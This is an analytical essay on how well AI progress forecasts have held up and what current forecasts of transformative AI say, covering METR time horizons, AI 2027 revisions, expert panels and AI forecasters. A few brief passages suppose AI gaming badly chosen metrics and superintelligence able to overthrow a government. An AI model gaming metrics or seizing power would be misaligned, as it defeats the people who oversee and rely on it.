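At a weekend workshop in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checked each claim in December 2026 and found that the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

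Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents, which is roughly what happened. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations, which was about right. But he also forecast a large increase in AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological networks, and AI persuasion that would change people's political views. He has since said that propaganda did not grow as much as he feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

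Nardo attributes good AI forecasts mainly to taking steady exponential trends seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no such trend for predicting how a president will see AI or whether two governments will negotiate. *AI 2027* has similar weaknesses. It predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories and their computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, although it now doubts that the survey it used was a good measure. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public attention. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

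This comparison is rough because some predictions are easier to mark wrong than others. Nardo counts "2026 is the age of the AI assistant" as correct, but a claim like that would be hard to mark wrong, whereas the predicted division of the internet plainly did not happen. Nardo also relies partly on Kokotajlo's assessment of his own work.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own one-year forecasts, offers some independent support. With half credit for partial successes, its forecasts scored 75% on products and companies, 67% on policy, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, though the last two categories had only four forecasts each. By the report's own account, its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the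 United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

Revenue, one sign of how much AI is used, has a measured trend, but forecasters still badly underestimated it. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which was reasonable given past growth, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The superforecasters whom Todd cites expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* put the leading company's annualized revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

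Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Spending on AI is evidence that people find it useful, but that spending can grow several-fold and still be small compared with a national economy.

### Forecasts that came too early

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By this account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". Things the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

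A delay of that size matters to anyone planning around a date, since eighteen months is three times as long as six. It was also observed in short forecasts. Nobody knows whether the delay grows with the length of the forecast, so that a leader's ten-year forecast should be read as ten to thirty years, or stays at about a year.

Many of the most prominent predictions were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counts one of them, about the mathematical Olympiad, as a success. In the four that missed, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025; Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would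 join the workforce in 2025.

The Ledger picks the loudest claims, which are likely to be the most extreme, so its 20% doesn't measure how often company leaders are right in general. It is also anonymous, and its grades are open to dispute. It marks Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while the AI Futures Project judged its own very similar prediction for 2025, that AIs would "function more like employees", to be fairly accurate. The Ledger's grader presumably had in mind a worker who could replace a person, and the AI Futures Project's grader a programming tool that takes instructions and works alone for a while.

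Driverless cars are a clearer case of overprediction. In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none carrying passengers in 2020. Even where the technology works, it spreads slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges more slowly. Driverless ride-hailing companies have to deal with city after city and "regulation after regulation", so he considered 7% by 2027 too high.

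How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are assessed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were transforming his profession. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents this as typical of a wider change of mind. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. A reviewer at the end of 2025 could fairly have concluded that the boldest forecasters had expected progress to be too fast, because it was then about a third slower than in *AI 2027*. Todd wrote ten months later, after a period of unusually rapid progress.

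Forecasters should correct for such underestimates in the areas where they occurred, but not predict faster progress in every technology. Those areas are software, test scores and mathematics, where a computer or an answer key can often check the result. The same correction would have made the 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture worse.

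## What do current forecasts of transformative AI say, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, the median member of a large expert panel had expected AGI around 2050. The two forecasts concern different events and make different assumptions about what companies and governments will do, so they disagree less than the gap in dates suggests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far AI can speed up its own development and how quickly the rest of the world can change in response.

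### An expert panel

The eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

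The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has an estimated 80% chance. Multiplying that chance by the chance of arrival by each date gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

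Panelists in the survey also answered a question closer to transformative AI, estimating AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts gave level 9 or 10 an average probability of 35%, well above the median of 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few very confident panelists can pull up an average. But the answers are also compatible, because AI could transform society without beating strong professionals in every office job, or before most of the panel agreed that it had.

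Among panelists who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average superforecaster's expected level had risen from 7.50 to 7.89, and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. The survey closed before that autumn's run of mathematical proofs.

One of its shorter-range forecasts looks too cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach a task time horizon of eight hours, at 80% success, by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that experts expected for the end of the year. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away, so at four to seven months per doubling, AI would get there between September 2026 and January 2027.

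### How METR measures task length

Most forecasts that extend a trend toward AGI have used the task time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results. The curve is equivalent to

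chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which fits a b of about 1. On that curve, its chance of completing a four-hour task was about 20%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

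The highest readings matter most for judging whether the trend is continuing, but they are the least reliable because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress in 2025 took place between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are still unreliable.

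### From task length to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how long a time horizon AI needs and how fast the horizon will grow. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.

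Jurkovic and Lifland started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. They disagreed widely about the horizon needed. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They also allowed for three possible growth curves, in which each doubling takes the same time as the last, 10% less, or 10% more.

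With 2,000 working hours in a year, 1.5 months is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes and 10 years is about 16. Leaving out their smaller adjustments, such as the one for cost and speed, the dates are:

| Time taken by each new doubling | 1.5 months needed | 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Same as the last | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more than the last | February 2031 | March 2039 |

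All six cases have the same starting point and current speed, yet their dates span more than eleven years. In the top row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. AI would therefore pass any time horizon, including 1,200 years, by December 2028. Lifland gave this kind of curve a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. Their main argument was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. They acknowledged that this may not be true of AI.

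So far the horizon has grown slightly faster than they assumed. It rose from 15 minutes to just over three hours in a little more than a year, doubling every three to four months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. But a year of data is too little to tell the three curves apart, for the same reason that early growth is a poor guide to a technology's ceiling.

### A year of revisions

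In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought forward their forecasts for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

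By August the AI Futures Project had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis for a date, because it was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. It gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In its simple version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate:

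months to go = doubling time × log₂ of (uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or 21 months, until May 2028. The weak point is today's uplift, which nobody knows. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. An uplift of 1.04 would delay the date to about spring 2030.

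Then in November, after METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again. All of them now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Several calculations supported the new date:

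| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend reports of how much AI speeds up research staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match METR's report | February 2027 |

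This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the methods depend on information about one company, so a mistake in that information would move several of the dates together. The revisions are also a reason for caution. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but a group whose central date moves by more than a year within three months should not expect its latest date to be very stable.

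### Individual judgments

Other forecasters rely less on a formal model. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and would at least match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

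Ege Erdil, who worked with Sevilla on the revised version of Laplace's rule and is now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel had Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss the chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI's own research, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge. Their headline dates of 2040 and 2027 make them seem much further apart. A median gives little information about how much probability a forecaster assigns to the early years, and full automation is a later and larger event than AI surpassing human experts.

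Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report, while many of the others are belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year.

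| Forecaster (2026) | Event | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (April–May) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039–2065 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November) | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Several extrapolations, plus judgment | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz (November) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Judgment | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
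| Christiano (November) | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | Judgment | One in three within a year |
| Patel (November) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Judgment | By 2030 |
| Erdil (November) | Full automation | Judgment | Median 2040 |

### Different events under similar names

Each of these rows describes a different event, except for those on the Superhuman AI Researcher. Some of the events could happen inside a single company before the public hears of them, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely recognized. Mowshowitz lists several other things people mean by a "timeline", including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

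A change of definition can move a forecast date by years even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same. A forecaster might expect the 80% time horizon for software to keep doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. A month-long task takes a person about 167 working hours, which is 54 times as long. Reaching that length would take just under six doublings, or 23 months from April 2026, so this forecaster would expect AI to manage month-long software tasks by March 2028.

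The same person would give a later date for AI managing month-long tasks in every office occupation. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the occupation with the shortest horizon is a thousand times behind software and improves at the same rate, it needs ten more doublings, which take another 40 months and move the date to July 2031. The date under the panel's definition also depends on the last occupation AI masters, because AI must succeed in *every* non-physical occupation.

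### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could do a day of a typical professional's work. The people it hires are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks also come mostly from software and related fields, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

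How much this matters depends on the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's task set, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's set. The time horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work, a gap of nearly two years of progress at a four-month doubling time. Someone who judges AI by its most impressive checkable results could easily expect it to handle everyday work two years too early. The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work is only four to six months of progress, though, and did not seem to be growing quickly.

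Some forecasts already include a correction for this. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle about six months of real work, and treated 10 years on METR's tasks as the equivalent. That 20-fold allowance makes the forecast date about 19 months later. The uplift method is meant to avoid the problem by measuring AI's effect on actual programmers, but it depends on how well people can judge their own speed.

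A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that the essay didn't match their experience at all. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and gives video editing as an example of a job it can't do. But Patel's forecast only requires AI to become good at one job, AI research, and then to improve itself at the rest.

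### Can AI speed up its own development?

Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon depend heavily on how much AI R&D is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, estimates that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

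The figures also depend on the choice of data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. On Anthropic's version of a combined index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, as METR guessed, it sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Starting from 1.4 instead gives about 1.3.

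A speed-up of 1.7 would bring dates forward even if it never grew. An intelligence explosion requires each speed-up in research to lead to further speed-ups, and Erdil regards whether this would happen as the main point of disagreement. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that the efficiency of their software doubles in a year, and that this doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes nine months and the one after it less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the next takes 18 months and the one after it 27. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it needs more than twice as much.

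Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that progress would keep accelerating for long, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs in order to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

Patel is optimistic largely because of progress in mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, and it can measure that. Comparing AI research to mathematics is reasonable, but testing a recipe can take a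 great deal of computing power and time, while a computer can usually check a formal proof with little of either.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since an AI can raise a badly chosen score without getting better at anything useful. Data may be an obstacle too. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Patel thinks AI can also take over the work of improving data, because most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering data and generating synthetic data. That may not hold for skills that people mostly learn on the job and seldom write down.

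Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. Shortly after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. The groups were tiny, but their answers suggest that tracking AI's performance on month-long research projects would be more useful than another test of day-long tasks, from which neither group expected to learn much.

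### Physical and social limits

The same forecasters disagreed about what would happen next. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster, but the gap between them remained. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters thought that technical and physical barriers would get in the way, and that people would intervene.

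This disagreement matters more for transformative AI than for AGI. An AI could outperform every researcher at computer-based work and still have to wait for someone to build a power station or run a clinical trial. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be striking progress, but still a long way from full automation. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that a much more capable AI would find faster ways to build things. Past technologies can't show who is right, because none of them could design its own factories.

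People could also decide to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues assume that they won't, while the expert panel's question makes no such assumption. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a pause. If they succeed and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, nobody will know whether one would have arrived without the pause.

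## Can better forecasters, human or AI, see further ahead?

Some people are consistently better than others at forecasting events a few months ahead, and by mid-2026 the best AI systems were about as good as those people. Nobody knows whether either would keep that advantage when forecasting ten or twenty years ahead, because hardly anyone has recorded enough long-range probabilities and waited to score them.

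### How the Good Judgment Project won

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events over two years.

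Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training, teamwork and tracking improved forecasters' accuracy. Training taught people to correct common biases, look for reference classes and average several estimates. Working in teams let them share information and question each other's reasons. Tracking meant finding the most accurate 2% of forecasters and putting them in elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters.

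If those 2% had merely been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. But they also had better teammates by then, so this does not show how much of their success came from talent.

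The project's other advantage was how it combined forecasts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the project's methods together beat a simple average of the crowd. One useful adjustment is to move the average away from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, find different evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds (7:3 × 7:3 = 49:9) and arrive at 84%.

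Most of the project's forecasts covered only the next one to six months. Reference classes and averaging should help over any time span, but finding talented forecasters requires many questions with known answers. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, explains that it considers people as superforecasters only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. Someone looking for talent at ten-year forecasts could ask all 100 questions at once, but would have to wait ten years for the scores and another ten to check that the top scorers weren't just lucky.

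Forecasters can also learn habits from short-term questions that hurt them on long-term ones. Metaculus tells its AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is sound advice for questions about the next three months, when an event with a 3% chance of happening each year has less than a 1% chance of happening, but the same event has a 53% chance of happening over 25 years. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

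### Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run views to trust?

The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study showed that some people have long-range skill. Being able to identify them from their short-run scores would be very useful. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a first test, because its participants also estimated the risk of disasters by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared those estimates with the participants' accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

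This result is limited evidence about long-range skill. The outcomes for 2100 are unknown, so the study could only compare forecasters' accuracy on other questions with their opinions about 2100. A correlation near zero means that the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest, but their estimates could still be closer to the truth. If the true risk of some disaster were 5%, good forecasters might give estimates from 3% to 8% and poor ones from 0.1% to 30%, without either group's estimates being consistently higher.

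The test could also have missed a real relationship. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill between groups to work with. Individuals may have differed more, but luck plays a large part in a score from 38 questions, and luck hides correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

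If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations almost that large.

So a good short-run record is not yet a reason to prefer one participant's view of 2100 over another's, but nobody has shown that it is irrelevant. The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.

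### Rewards for answers that come too late

Suppose an organizer promises to pay $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast about an event 25 years away. A forecaster who could improve an expected score from 0.20 to 0.17 with a week's research would expect to earn an extra $30 at the end of that period, which is worth about $9 today at 5% interest. If the question is about human extinction, a forecaster who correctly expects it can't be rewarded, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment.

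Organizers can pay forecasters before the outcome is known if they score forecasts against something else. One method, reciprocal scoring, splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. This gives forecasters a reason to work out what careful colleagues would conclude, even if nobody will ever learn the answer. But the method rewards conformity. A forecaster who has good evidence for 40% but expects the other group's median to be 5% earns most by answering 5%, which doesn't reflect that evidence.

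Scoring everyone against a panel of proven forecasters should reduce the influence of careless colleagues. But it works only if the panel's skill extends to the question being asked, and the panel's record will usually cover only short-run forecasts. This approach can fail on AI progress. As the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but it solved one in September.

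| Forecast in summer 2026 | Squared gap from the panel's 5% | Squared gap from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Under panel scoring, the much better forecast would have earned less.

A third approach replaces one distant question with a chain of nearer ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees" about risks from advanced AI. The aim is to find events that will be settled soon and would change a person's long-run estimate. Say a forecaster gives some disaster a 20% chance by 2100. She also sees a 30% chance of a warning sign by 2028, and would raise her estimate to 40% if it appeared. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 11% if it doesn't, because

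0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%

The organizer can score the 30% in 2028, but the 40% and the 11%, which cover most of what people wanted to know, can't be tested until 2100. A forecaster could predict every warning sign correctly and still be wrong about what the signs mean. The trees are better for locating disagreements. If two people who disagree about 2100 also disagree about 2028, the result in 2028 will give one of them a reason to reconsider.

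### AI forecasters catch up on short questions

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that takes it through a long research process, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes. A system from the company Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

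The main comparison of AI with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time.

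*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by the autumn superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8. Answering 50% every time scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who always gave 68.9% to whatever then happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10. Both people and AI systems are therefore far from perfect, even on short-range questions.

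Forecasters had expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster on the Institute's expert panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. In October 2025 the Institute had drawn a straight line through past scores, which pointed to parity in November 2026. Parity is easier to reach than a clear win, but the straight-line projection still looks closer to what happened.

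Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with few updates, and the newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. The Institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026.

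Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions over the same period and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The points come from the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened, so on yes-or-no questions they convert roughly as follows:

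| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Bots' probability for an outcome that professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Selection mattered for bots too, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Hatch notes that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, but AI has now come very close to skilled people in two separate contests.

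### Copied prices and leaked answers

An AI system can do well on a short-range question by finding someone else's good forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's answers on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the same test, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Using a market price is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but few questions about 2050 have an active market, so a forecaster whose strength is interpreting prices will rarely have one to use.

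One could try to measure long-range skill without waiting by hindcasting, such as asking an AI system questions from 2005 about 2025. But unlike a formula for extending a trend, a language model may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome. Telling it to ignore that information does not help. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models tried to answer as if the outcome were unknown.

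Search tools can also leak later information, because old web pages may include later additions and search engines often get dates wrong. The developers of the AIA Forecaster system found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but if a system reads twenty results per question and the leaks are evenly spread, 28% of questions will have at least one. The choice of questions can also give clues, because someone in 2026 who writes questions "from 2005" will tend to ask about things that turned out to matter.

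The review gives such reasons for doubting several claims of superhuman forecasting. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). It beat the crowd only after its developers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's, and the result did not hold up on other questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus's contests avoid leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, which also limits them to questions that resolve soon.

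### From "what will happen" to "what if"

AI forecasters have some strengths that should help at long range. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, says he has changed his mind since writing in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies where a person would have to guess. A planner could ask for twenty reference classes instead of two, though the system would still have to choose which ones to rely on.

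More intelligence may also help less as the horizon grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. It suggests that a brilliant enough forecaster could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That suggestion seems too strong, since the answer depends partly on laws nobody has proposed and inventions nobody has made.

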